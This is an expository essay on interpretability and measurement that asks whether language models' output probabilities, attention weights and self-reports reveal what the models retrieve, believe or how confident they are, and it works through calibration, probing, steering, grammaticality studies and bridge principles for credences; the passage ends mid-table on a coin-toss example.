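# Token probabilities, attention weights and self-reports as evidence about what happens inside language models

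## How output probabilities, attention weights and self-reports are produced

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns every item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models with further training. Their developers choose the training data and procedure, but nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to get from a question to an answer. Those rules are implicit in billions of numerical parameters.

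Researchers who want to know what a model knows, or how sure it is, rely on indirect evidence, commonly of three kinds. Output probabilities are the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how much the computation at one position in the text draws on another position. Self-reports are text the model produces when somebody asks about its own knowledge, confidence, states or reasons. Researchers have treated each of these as a measure of what a model retrieves or believes. Whether they are right to do so depends a good deal on where in the computation the evidence comes from.

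### From a question to the next token

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question "Who directed Fight Club?" to explain how a model generates text. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each an ID number. The network receives these IDs rather than the letters. An embedding layer then replaces each ID with a vector, a long list of numbers. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors.

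These vectors pass through a stack of layers, in a design called the transformer. At each layer the model holds one vector for each token position, and this vector is the hidden state. A layer updates the hidden state by adding to it twice, once from an attention step and once from a feed-forward step (MLP in the usual notation):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

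Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The feed-forward step works on each position by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, reports that attention mainly routes and combines information across the text, while feed-forward layers transform it and often supply facts from the model's parameters. If so, attention carries information about "Fight" and "Club" to the end of the question, and feed-forward layers contribute most of the link between the film and its director.

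A position can draw only on itself and on what stands before it. The last position is thus the only one with access to the whole question, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the prediction of the next token comes from there. A final matrix turns the last hidden state at that position into one raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature,

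$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had just three tokens, "David", "Quentin" and "Sofia", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The difference between the logits of two rival answers, called the logit margin, determines the ratio of their probabilities. A margin of 1 makes "David" about 2.7 times as probable as "Quentin", whatever the other logits are. But the probability of "David" depends on every logit in the vocabulary. If the logit of "Sofia" rose from 0 to 3, the probability of "David" would drop from 0.67 to 0.24, even though its margin over "Quentin" would still be 1.

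Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. Low values sharpen the distribution and high values flatten it, but the order of the tokens stays the same:

| Temperature | David | Quentin | Sofia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, and the same state of the network can produce a token probability of 0.87 at one temperature and 0.51 at another. Researchers who use a probability as a measurement normally take it at temperature 1.

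The program then chooses a token, usually by taking the most probable one or by sampling one at random, weighted by the probabilities. If it chooses "David", it appends that token to the question and runs the model on the longer text, which may give "Fincher". It repeats this process until the answer is complete.

### Where each reading is taken

Attention weights are computed partway through this process, by several attention heads working in parallel in each layer. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can draw on. A head at the question mark might put 0.6 on "Club" and spread the remaining 0.4 over other positions. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each would produce 1,024 sets of weights for the last position alone, and later layers continue to process the results. Each weight only scales a separate value vector, which determines what information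 is passed along.

A language model produces next-token probabilities at the end of a single forward pass. They contain far more information than the text, which shows only the sampled token and not how likely the alternatives were. But many interfaces to commercial models show outside users only the 20 highest-scoring tokens, according to *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026).

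Researchers get a self-report by asking the model another question. After the answer "David Fincher", they might ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and the model might write "75%". This stated confidence is sampled from new next-token probabilities, computed at a later position from a longer text, and nothing in the architecture makes it match the 0.67 probability that "David" had earlier. Some researchers skip the sampling. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ask models to rate a state from 0 to 9, then average the ten digits, weighting each by its probability as the first token of the answer. This kind of self-report is calculated directly from next-token probabilities, after a question about the model instead of the world.

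### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The meaning of a softmax output depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its training loss is higher when it gives less probability to the token that actually came next, and lowest on average when it gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs. Developers turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it on example conversations, usually followed by preference or reinforcement training, which makes responses more probable when human raters or an automatic score favour them. A probability in the resulting model therefore reflects both how text tends to continue and which responses were favoured during training.

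One place where this shows is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The standard measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ predictions by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, often ten of them, and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

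*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a base model would be calibrated without being trained to be. If a model were 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its training loss, and a long training run should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument applies only where the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. It also depends on the loss, and preference training uses a different one. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and found the one with preference training badly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version trained only on example conversations did better. Since those two share the same kind of loss, the miscalibration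 probably comes more from preference training than from training on conversations.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the size of the effect in six open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It tested each base model, its instruction-tuned version on the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned version with its chat template, the markers that divide a text into user and assistant turns. Across these three setups, average accuracy rose from 68% to 72% to 73%, and average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 to 0.22. The increase in error varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma 3.

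A well-calibrated score can also be useless. A model that gives 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does not show which answers to trust. Researchers measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, called discrimination, usually with AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found nearly constant confidence in many instruction-tuned models, which put nearly all their probability on one option for almost every question. The calibration error then mostly reflects overall accuracy. Models trained to reason at length before answering differed by developer. gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated their probability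 on one option, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect differences in training but could not inspect the training set-ups.

### What a reading might stand for

All three readings are proxies, quantities that people measure in place of something they cannot measure directly, as a school uses exam marks to measure understanding. A proxy can fail to measure its target, as when an exam is so easy that everyone gets full marks. It can also track something else that usually accompanies the target, such as practice on past papers. The second fault is harder to notice because the proxy works well as long as the two occur together. The probability of "David" can have either fault. It may be low in a model that has the fact but tends to begin its answers with "The", and it may be high because "David Fincher" is a common string in writing about films.

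Three candidates for the target recur in the research, and people often switch between them without saying so.

A reading may show retrieval, meaning that the model used a particular piece of information to produce its output. The information may come from the prompt (context retrieval) or from the parameters (recall from weights). In either case, removing it should change the answer unless the model has another source for it.

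A reading may show that the model believes Fincher directed the film, meaning that it takes this to be true, perhaps to some degree (a credence). We would then expect the same state to appear when the question is reworded, and to affect what the model later says about related matters.

A reading may instead show only statistics of the output. In that case, a probability of 0.67 on "David" describes how the model continues this text, but doesn't support any conclusion about what the model retrieved or treats as true.

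The candidates are compatible with one another. A model might recall the director from its weights without having anything that deserves to be called a belief. Every next-token probability is a statistic of the output, but any claim that it is more than that needs evidence.

### Checking a reading against the inside of the model

The simplest way to get evidence from a model's hidden states is to use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. A researcher collects hidden states from many inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, trains the probe on them, and tests it on new inputs. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information about the label in a form the probe can decode.

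Decoding information from a model's hidden states with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested models that process both images and text. They gave the models a picture of coloured objects and asked them to say in one word whether it contained, for example, a blue sphere. Probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of background objects that the question did not mention. Probes on the two leading logits, in effect "Yes" and "No", recovered mainly things that affected the response, such as how much noise blurred the picture. Much of the decodable information evidently has little effect on the answer.

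A probe may also pick up a correlate of the property or, if it is complex enough, learn to compute the property from its input. As a safeguard, researchers often train the same probe on random labels. If it scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the random one, the 90% is only weak evidence that the model represents the property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take low accuracy to mean that the property is absent, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) rightly calls this poor evidence, since a different probe might have succeeded.

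To find out whether the model uses what a probe decodes, researchers have to intervene. In steering they add a vector to the hidden states while the model runs,

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ is often the average hidden state over one set of examples minus the average over a contrasting set. If pushing along a supposed "true versus false" direction makes the model affirm statements it used to deny, that direction influences the output. A strong push may disturb several things at once, however, so a successful steering experiment does not by itself explain how the model normally reaches its answer.

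Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the hidden state from another run. A researcher might run the model on "Who directed Pulp Fiction?", save the hidden state at one layer and position, and insert it at the same place while the model processes "Who directed Fight Club?". If the logit for "Quentin" rises relative to the logit for "David", the inserted state carries information that the answer depends on. If nothing changes, that is weaker evidence that the hidden state doesn't matter, because models often hold the same information in several places and, as Barez and colleagues warn, an alternative pathway can preserve the behaviour.

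Martorell and Bianchi used two of these tools, probes and steering, to check a self-report. They trained probes for four states in eight instruction-tuned models, including happy versus sad and interested versus bored, and confirmed that steering along each probe changed the tone of the models' replies as expected. They then compared the probes with the models' ratings of themselves over 100 conversations per model. Even in the cases with a clear positive association, the probe score before the rating question explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the rating, while the score just after the question explained 13.6%. The question had shifted the probed state, and an unrelated question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. The rating therefore largely failed to reflect the state before the question, which was presumably what it was meant to measure. The rating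 tracked the probe for its own state more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 pairings of model and state. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the happiness rating had a standardised association of 0.10 with the happiness probe and 0.77 with the interest probe.

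## What the probability of a text measures

A next-token probability covers a single token. To compare whole sentences, researchers multiply these probabilities together. By the chain rule, the probability a model gives to a text of $N$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. The products are tiny, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

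$$P(w_1 \dots w_N) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1}), \qquad \log P = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

This quantity, the string probability, depends on many things besides whether a sentence is true or grammatical. Suppose a model gave the following invented probabilities, with each word and the full stop counting as one token:

| Sentence | Token probabilities | String probability | Log |
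|---|---|---|---|
| Cats have nine lives. | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | −13.3 |
| Cats have tails. | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | −15.4 |
| Cats has tails. | 0.001 × 0.005 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | −18.4 |
| Cats have tails and whiskers. | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | −19.3 |
| Cats have spleens. | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.00002 × 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −21.6 |
| Ocelots have tails. | 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −22.3 |

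The most probable sentence is false, but it is a stock phrase. The ungrammatical sentence comes third, ahead of three sentences that are grammatical and true. One of those three is longer, and each extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number no greater than 1. Another is about something people seldom mention, and the last begins with a rare word. The wordings of a statement also share its probability, so a fact with many possible wordings may get little probability in any one of them.

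Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens corrects for length. The sentence about whiskers then scores −3.2 per token, against −4.6 for "Cats has tails". But the sentences about spleens and about ocelots still score lowest, at −5.4 and −5.6.

### Why researchers compare minimal pairs

The usual remedy is to compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in only one feature. In the example, "Cats have tails" is 20 times as probable as "Cats has tails". If the model handles agreement equally well for ocelots, "Ocelots have tails" will also be 20 times as probable as "Ocelots has tails", even though both are far less probable than the sentences about cats. The probabilities of the words before the difference cancel in this ratio, but those of the words after it cancel only if the model gives them the same probability in both contexts.

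Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give this practice a formal basis. They treat a sentence as the result of a message $m$ that somebody wants to convey and of whether that person conveys it grammatically. Let $\varepsilon$ be the small chance of an error. For a grammatical sentence $s$ and its ungrammatical partner $s'$, they derive

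$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

where $A$ depends on how many different errors are possible and on how probable the messages of neighbouring sentences are. Subtracting one from the other removes $\log P(m)$, and with it most of the influence of topic and rare words. This leaves the cost of the error, plus whatever the pair failed to hold constant.

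That remainder can be large. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". People write about a "he" far more often than about anyone named Cordelia, so a model could give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability even if it has learned the rule for "herself". They found such a case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The frequency of the differing word also affects a sentence's probability, and an error that people often make should lower it less than one they rarely make.

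Across 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, the predictions of this account mostly held. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message. In the pairs with human ratings, larger differences in log probability went with larger differences in rated acceptability. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences and used probability alone to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

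Evelina Leivada and colleagues, whose criticism Hu and colleagues respond to, regard poor separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as a problem for the whole method. They argue that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so if string probability reflected grammar, some threshold should divide good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that pooled sentences carry different messages, and that these differences can outweigh the drop in probability caused by an error. Poor separation is therefore compatible with excellent knowledge of grammar. This answers one argument against such knowledge but doesn't provide evidence for it.

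The defence also doesn't extend from grammar to truth. "Cats have tails" and "Cats has tails" convey the same message, so $\log P(m)$ cancels. But a true sentence and its false rival always convey different messages, as "Cats have one life" and "Cats have nine lives" do. Comparing their probabilities therefore partly measures how often people write each one, however closely the wording matches.

### Grammaticality in the hidden states

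A string's probability is computed from the model's final output, so a model might keep grammaticality and likelihood separate in its hidden states and combine them only at the end. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this by probing six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and out-of-copyright books and damaged a copy of each. They inserted one to five random words in some, deleted one to five words from others, and shuffled five neighbouring words in the rest. They then trained a linear classifier, the probe, to tell originals from damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token, and picked the best layer using held-out sentences made the same way. Finally, they tested the probe on collections that linguists had built to cover real grammatical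 contrasts, such as "The cats licked themselves" against "The cats licked itself". Because the training errors were crude, success on these tests is fairly good evidence that the probe had picked up something general.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 84% of the pairs in BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs, compared with 78% for string probability corrected for length. The gap was wider when the same sentences were scored individually, with an AUC of 0.76 for the probe and about 0.60 for string probability. But string probability did better than the probe in all six models on pairs that tested ellipsis or the agreement of words like "themselves", and in all four models tested on Dutch pairs.

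A probe could do well on grammar by detecting unlikely text. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried pairs of grammatical sentences where one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". On these pairs, string probability clearly beat the probe, which is hard to explain if the two measure the same thing. The rank correlation between them was also modest, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and test set.

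Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, addressed the same worry more directly and with a simpler probe. They computed its direction $\theta$ the way many steering vectors are computed, by subtracting the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones. Once the hidden states are centred, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if its hidden state $x$ satisfies $\theta \cdot x > 0$. In one experiment, they trained the probe on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the material and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on new sentences, or even classified them backwards. Across 25 base models, the largest average drop in accuracy was 3.2 percentage points.

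Probes trained on grammar also worked in 11% of tests on other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of tests on grammar. Removing the component shared with these properties barely changed performance on grammar, which suggests that the probes relied on it only slightly.

The two studies differ on small models. Li and Kim found that string probability beat their probe by up to 13 points on minimal pairs in the smaller models, and that the probe caught up and sometimes overtook it as models grew. Wang and colleagues found an advantage for the probe even at 1 billion parameters. The most likely reason is that Li and Kim always read the final layer with a deliberately weak probe, while Wang and colleagues chose the best layer and fitted a stronger classifier.

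Either way, string probability understates how well these models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences internally. Roni Katzir, a linguist who criticizes the use of language models as theories of human language, had called the distinction between grammaticality and likelihood "entirely foreign" to language models, a claim that now looks too strong. But neither team altered the hidden states to see whether the output changed, so the results show that the models contain information about grammaticality, but not how they use it.

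### Asking a model instead of measuring it

A researcher could also skip all of this and ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this approach with direct measurement. They used six models, three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, on four tasks:

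| Task | Material | Direct measurement | Measurement through a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the actual last word | Probability of the same word after a question about what comes next |
| Compare two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which word is more probable | Which word is more probable after a question that names both |
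| Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs | Which sentence is more probable | "Yes" against "No" after a question about one sentence |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable | "1" against "2" after a question about both |

Both methods read token probabilities, so this was not a contest between numbers and generated text. The difference lay in what the probabilities were about. In the direct method they belonged to the sentence itself, and in the other they belonged to an answer about the sentence. (For Flan-T5, which doesn't simply predict text from left to right, the researchers approximated sentence probability by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden words.)

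Hu and Levy tried three kinds of prompt, ordered by how far they depart from the direct method. The closest had a simple question followed by the sentence, so in the prediction task the answer came right after the unfinished text. The next replaced the question with an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant". The most distant put the sentence before the question, which separated the unfinished text from the answer.

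Direct measurement did best in nearly every comparison. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better after the instruction. When the prompt showed both sentences of a pair instead of one, accuracy rose in every model that had performed above chance.

To check whether the two methods also agreed item by item, the researchers correlated the difference in log probability for each pair under the direct method with the corresponding difference under each prompt. The correlation generally weakened as the prompt became less direct, and again as the task moved away from predicting a word. The models gave different probabilities with the question "What word is most likely to come next?" than without it, although a model that fully understood the question should give the same probabilities in both cases.

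A small trial in Mandarin with one GPT-3.5 model gave partly opposite results. When the task was to compare two sentences, prompting reached an accuracy of 0.8 and direct measurement only 0.6. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may benefit from the extra Chinese text in the prompt. So direct measurement can evidently underestimate a model's ability too.

The study tested only models available at the time. It included no chat models, because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for them, and no prompts with worked examples. More recently, Wang and colleagues gave their six base models a few examples and then asked for a yes or no on each sentence. The probes were more accurate than the prompted answers in every model and on every test set, and the two smallest models answered almost at random on BLiMP. This agrees with the earlier result, but it compares prompts with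 probes, not with string probabilities. Base models are also the least prepared to answer questions, so the size of the gap may be quite different in a large assistant. Song, Hu and Mahowald have since studied whether a model's judgements track its own probabilities in particular.

Failing a prompt does not show that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned every rule of agreement and still be unable to answer a prompt asking which sentences are grammatical.

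A successful probability comparison shows only that the model is more inclined to continue "Cats" with "have" than with "has". That inclination may come from a general rule or from many memorised phrases, and minimal pairs with unfamiliar words can help tell these apart. The comparison is not a judgement by the model, because only the researcher has classified either sentence as correct.

### Prompting as a behavioural science

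In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend prompting against the view that it is an inferior way to study models. They separate prompt engineering, the search for wording that gets a better score, from prompt science, which varies prompts systematically to test a claim that could turn out false. For example, models decode ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places much better when the shift is 1, 3 or 13, which are common on the internet, than when it is another number. Researchers can discover this without looking inside the model, and it is evidence about where the ability came from.

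Much of the apparent conflict with Hu and Levy comes from different definitions of prompting. Holtzman and Tan define it as any use of natural language to interact with a model while observing its text or its output probabilities. Under this definition, it is also prompting to give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and read the probabilities of "is" and "are". Hu and Levy's whole experiment would qualify as prompt science, because it varied the prompt in a controlled way and made a testable claim about the effect.

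Critics complain that small changes in wording can change a model's answers. Holtzman and Tan respond that a model by itself doesn't answer questions, and that only the combination of model, prompt and decoding method (the rule for choosing tokens) is a complete system to evaluate. They regard sensitivity to wording as useful evidence about what influences the model. This is a reasonable defence of studying behaviour, but it also supports Hu and Levy's caution about what to conclude when a model answers badly. A bad answer is a failure of the whole combination, and the same model might succeed with another prompt.

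At one point they go further and claim that difficulty in describing a task to a model is a "powerful signal" that the model lacks an accurate representation of the concepts needed to understand it. This may be true of the concepts in the question. A model that fails when asked for "a good sentence of English" may well have a poor grasp of what that phrase means. But the direct measurements show that a model can fail such a question and still have the grammar the question was meant to test. Failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the grammar if many different prompts fail, worked examples don't help, and probability comparisons also fail.

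Direct measurement isn't always possible, however. Hu and Levy themselves give the example of asking which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed. A string's probability depends on both properties, so no simple comparison of probabilities answers the question, but we can at least ask the model in a prompt.

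## From answer probabilities to degrees of confidence

Suppose we ask a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70. It is tempting to conclude that the model is 70% confident that Fincher directed the film. This attributes a credence to the model, a degree of belief in a proposition, and it follows only if several other things are true:

- The 0.70 comes from the model and not from a setting the user chose, such as the temperature.
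- The probability of the token "Yes" is the probability that the model will affirm the statement in some form.
- The model's tendency to affirm the statement reflects how strongly it holds the statement to be true, and not a habit of agreeing or a bias towards one label.
- The same question in other words would produce the same number.
- The model has credences, so there is something for the number to measure.

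Measuring at temperature 1, the usual value in training, takes care of the first premise. The others are harder to secure.

Keeling and Street, who supplied the Fight Club example, argue that researchers mean such attributions literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

They argue for the literal reading of "the model is 70% confident" by ruling out two alternatives. Researchers attribute to models confidence in statements about films and geography, not just about tokens, so the phrase doesn't seem to be shorthand for a claim about which token follows which. Many of these researchers also say they want to train honest models, and they worry that a model could seem calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry only makes sense if producing the right number differs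 from having the confidence, so the phrase doesn't seem to be shorthand for "we can extract a useful number from this model" either.

Keeling and Street ask whether language models have credences of the kind people have, which help to cause behaviour. Probes can predict from a model's hidden states, better than chance, whether a statement is true, so the model has information about truth, but that information need not take the form of belief. A probe would also succeed if the model had desires about the statements and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth. Even if the model had a belief-like state, that state might not come in degrees.

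### Bridge principles

Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement start from the fact that a model's probabilities belong to tokens, while credences belong to propositions. We therefore need a rule for getting from token probabilities to credences, which they call a bridge principle. They consider three. Suppose the model gave these invented probabilities to the first token of its answer: "Yes" 0.55, "yes" 0.15, "No" 0.20 and everything else 0.10.

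| Principle | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Additive: the total for all tokens that mean yes | 0.55 + 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Normalised: that total as a share of all yes and no tokens | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) | 0.78 |

The simple principle makes the credence depend on a capital letter. The additive principle avoids this, but it implies a credence of 0.70 that Fincher directed the film and 0.20 that he didn't. The remaining 0.10 of the probability is on tokens that may have nothing to do with the question, such as "triangle". The normalised principle excludes those tokens.

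However, the remaining tokens may also include "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the statement. Suppose the model had instead given "Yes" 0.30, "No" 0.10 and "Probably" 0.60. The credence is 0.75 if we ignore "Probably", 0.90 if we count it as a yes, and 0.72 if we treat it as a report of 70% confidence. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a token's probability with the degree of confidence it expresses.

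They also point out that a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same thing. A principle based on either wording would be arbitrary. We could average over many wordings, but we would need to know which to include and why the average should equal the model's credence.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, nevertheless defend a version of the normalised principle. They take the question "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". Calling this total $as(p)$ and the matching total for dissent $ds(p)$, they define the credence as

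$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Nobody can list every way to say yes, so they suggest using only "yes" and "no" in practice. In the first example, counting only the capitalised forms of these two words would give 0.55 / 0.75, or 0.73, instead of 0.78. The accuracy of this approximation will vary from model to model.

To solve the problem of "probably", Hofweber and colleagues propose leaving out phrases that describe the model's own certainty. A model should say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and researchers can check this only if they measure the credence separately. This is a good reason, but in the example with "Probably" at 0.60, the credence is then based on only 40% of the distribution.

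The definition does not require the credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat this as a requirement of rationality, so a model can violate it and still have credences. Their argument for the requirement uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in a statement and 0.4 in its negation. Its score is 0.20 if the statement is true (0.2² + 0.4²) and 1.00 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.18 and 0.98, so they are closer to the truth either way. A model that aims at truth should therefore have credences that add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues think training for truthfulness can give a model this aim, and that a base model, which only learns to predict text, generally lacks it.

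They accept that their definition captures only what shows in a model's answers, so it would fail for a model that lies. The definition also relies on a single form of question, so it doesn't answer the objection about equivalent wordings.

### Competing wordings and option letters

The bridge principles concern yes-or-no questions. Longer answers cause more trouble because there are more ways to say the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may get a higher probability just because it is a more common word.

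Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:".

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{lead-in})}$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the lead-in, while "puddle" has 0.003 and 0.0001. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times as probable and "puddle" only 30 times, so the correction selects "whirlpool bath". For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions and from 61% to 67% on a set of common-sense questions, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another set of school science questions. A score of 200 isn't a probability, so the correction can help choose an answer but doesn't measure the model's confidence in it.

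*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing wordings cannot change which option ranks first if the total probability on strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. For example, if two options get 0.60 and 0.25, the remaining 0.15 is smaller than the gap of 0.35, so the first option stays ahead. But some or all of that 0.15 could belong to other wordings of the leading answer, so its true total could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.75.

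Researchers often avoid competing wordings by labelling the options A, B, C and D and comparing the probabilities of the letters. This introduces new distortions, because models can give a letter or a position in the list a higher probability regardless of the answer there. Suppose a model would give two answers equal probability based on their content, but the logit for A is 1 higher than the logit for B whichever answer each letter labels. The first answer then gets 0.73 when listed as A and 0.27 when listed as B. Averaging over both orders gives 0.50, but anyone who tried only one order would measure a difference caused entirely by the labels.

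The letter with the highest probability may also differ from the answer the model then writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders, and a standard set of exam questions called MMLU. For every question, they compared the most probable option at the first token with the option chosen in the full written answer, which a trained classifier identified.

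On the survey questions, the model's most probable letter and its written answer disagreed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals were a major cause. A model about to write "I cannot give an opinion" still gives some probability to each letter, so one letter still ranks highest. Asking for an answer that starts with a letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it. When the prompt instead contained a sample answer, "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's top letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

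The mismatch also affects estimates of what models know. On the exam questions, the smallest Llama 2 model got 41% right when judged by its written answers and 35% when judged by its first tokens, and the two methods gave different answers to half of the questions. On the survey questions, written answers were more consistent than first-token answers when the order of the options changed, in five of the six models. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers matched.

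These models are now old, and the mismatch was smaller in the larger Llama 2 models, so current assistants may do much better. The check is still worth making, because we learn little about a model from the probability it gives the letter C if it was going to begin its answer with another word.

### A coin toss with several correct answers

These distortions all concern how to get from a token to an answer. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, raise a more basic problem. Even without any distortion, the probability of an answer may not be meant to match the probability that the answer is true. They argue that predicting text, giving the best response and estimating the probability of an event call for different distributions.

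Consider a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. What probability should an ideal model give to "heads"?

| Request | What the model should do | Probability of writing "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a story in which somebody tosses the coin | Match how often such stories say "heads" | Depends on the stories, perhaps 0.7 |
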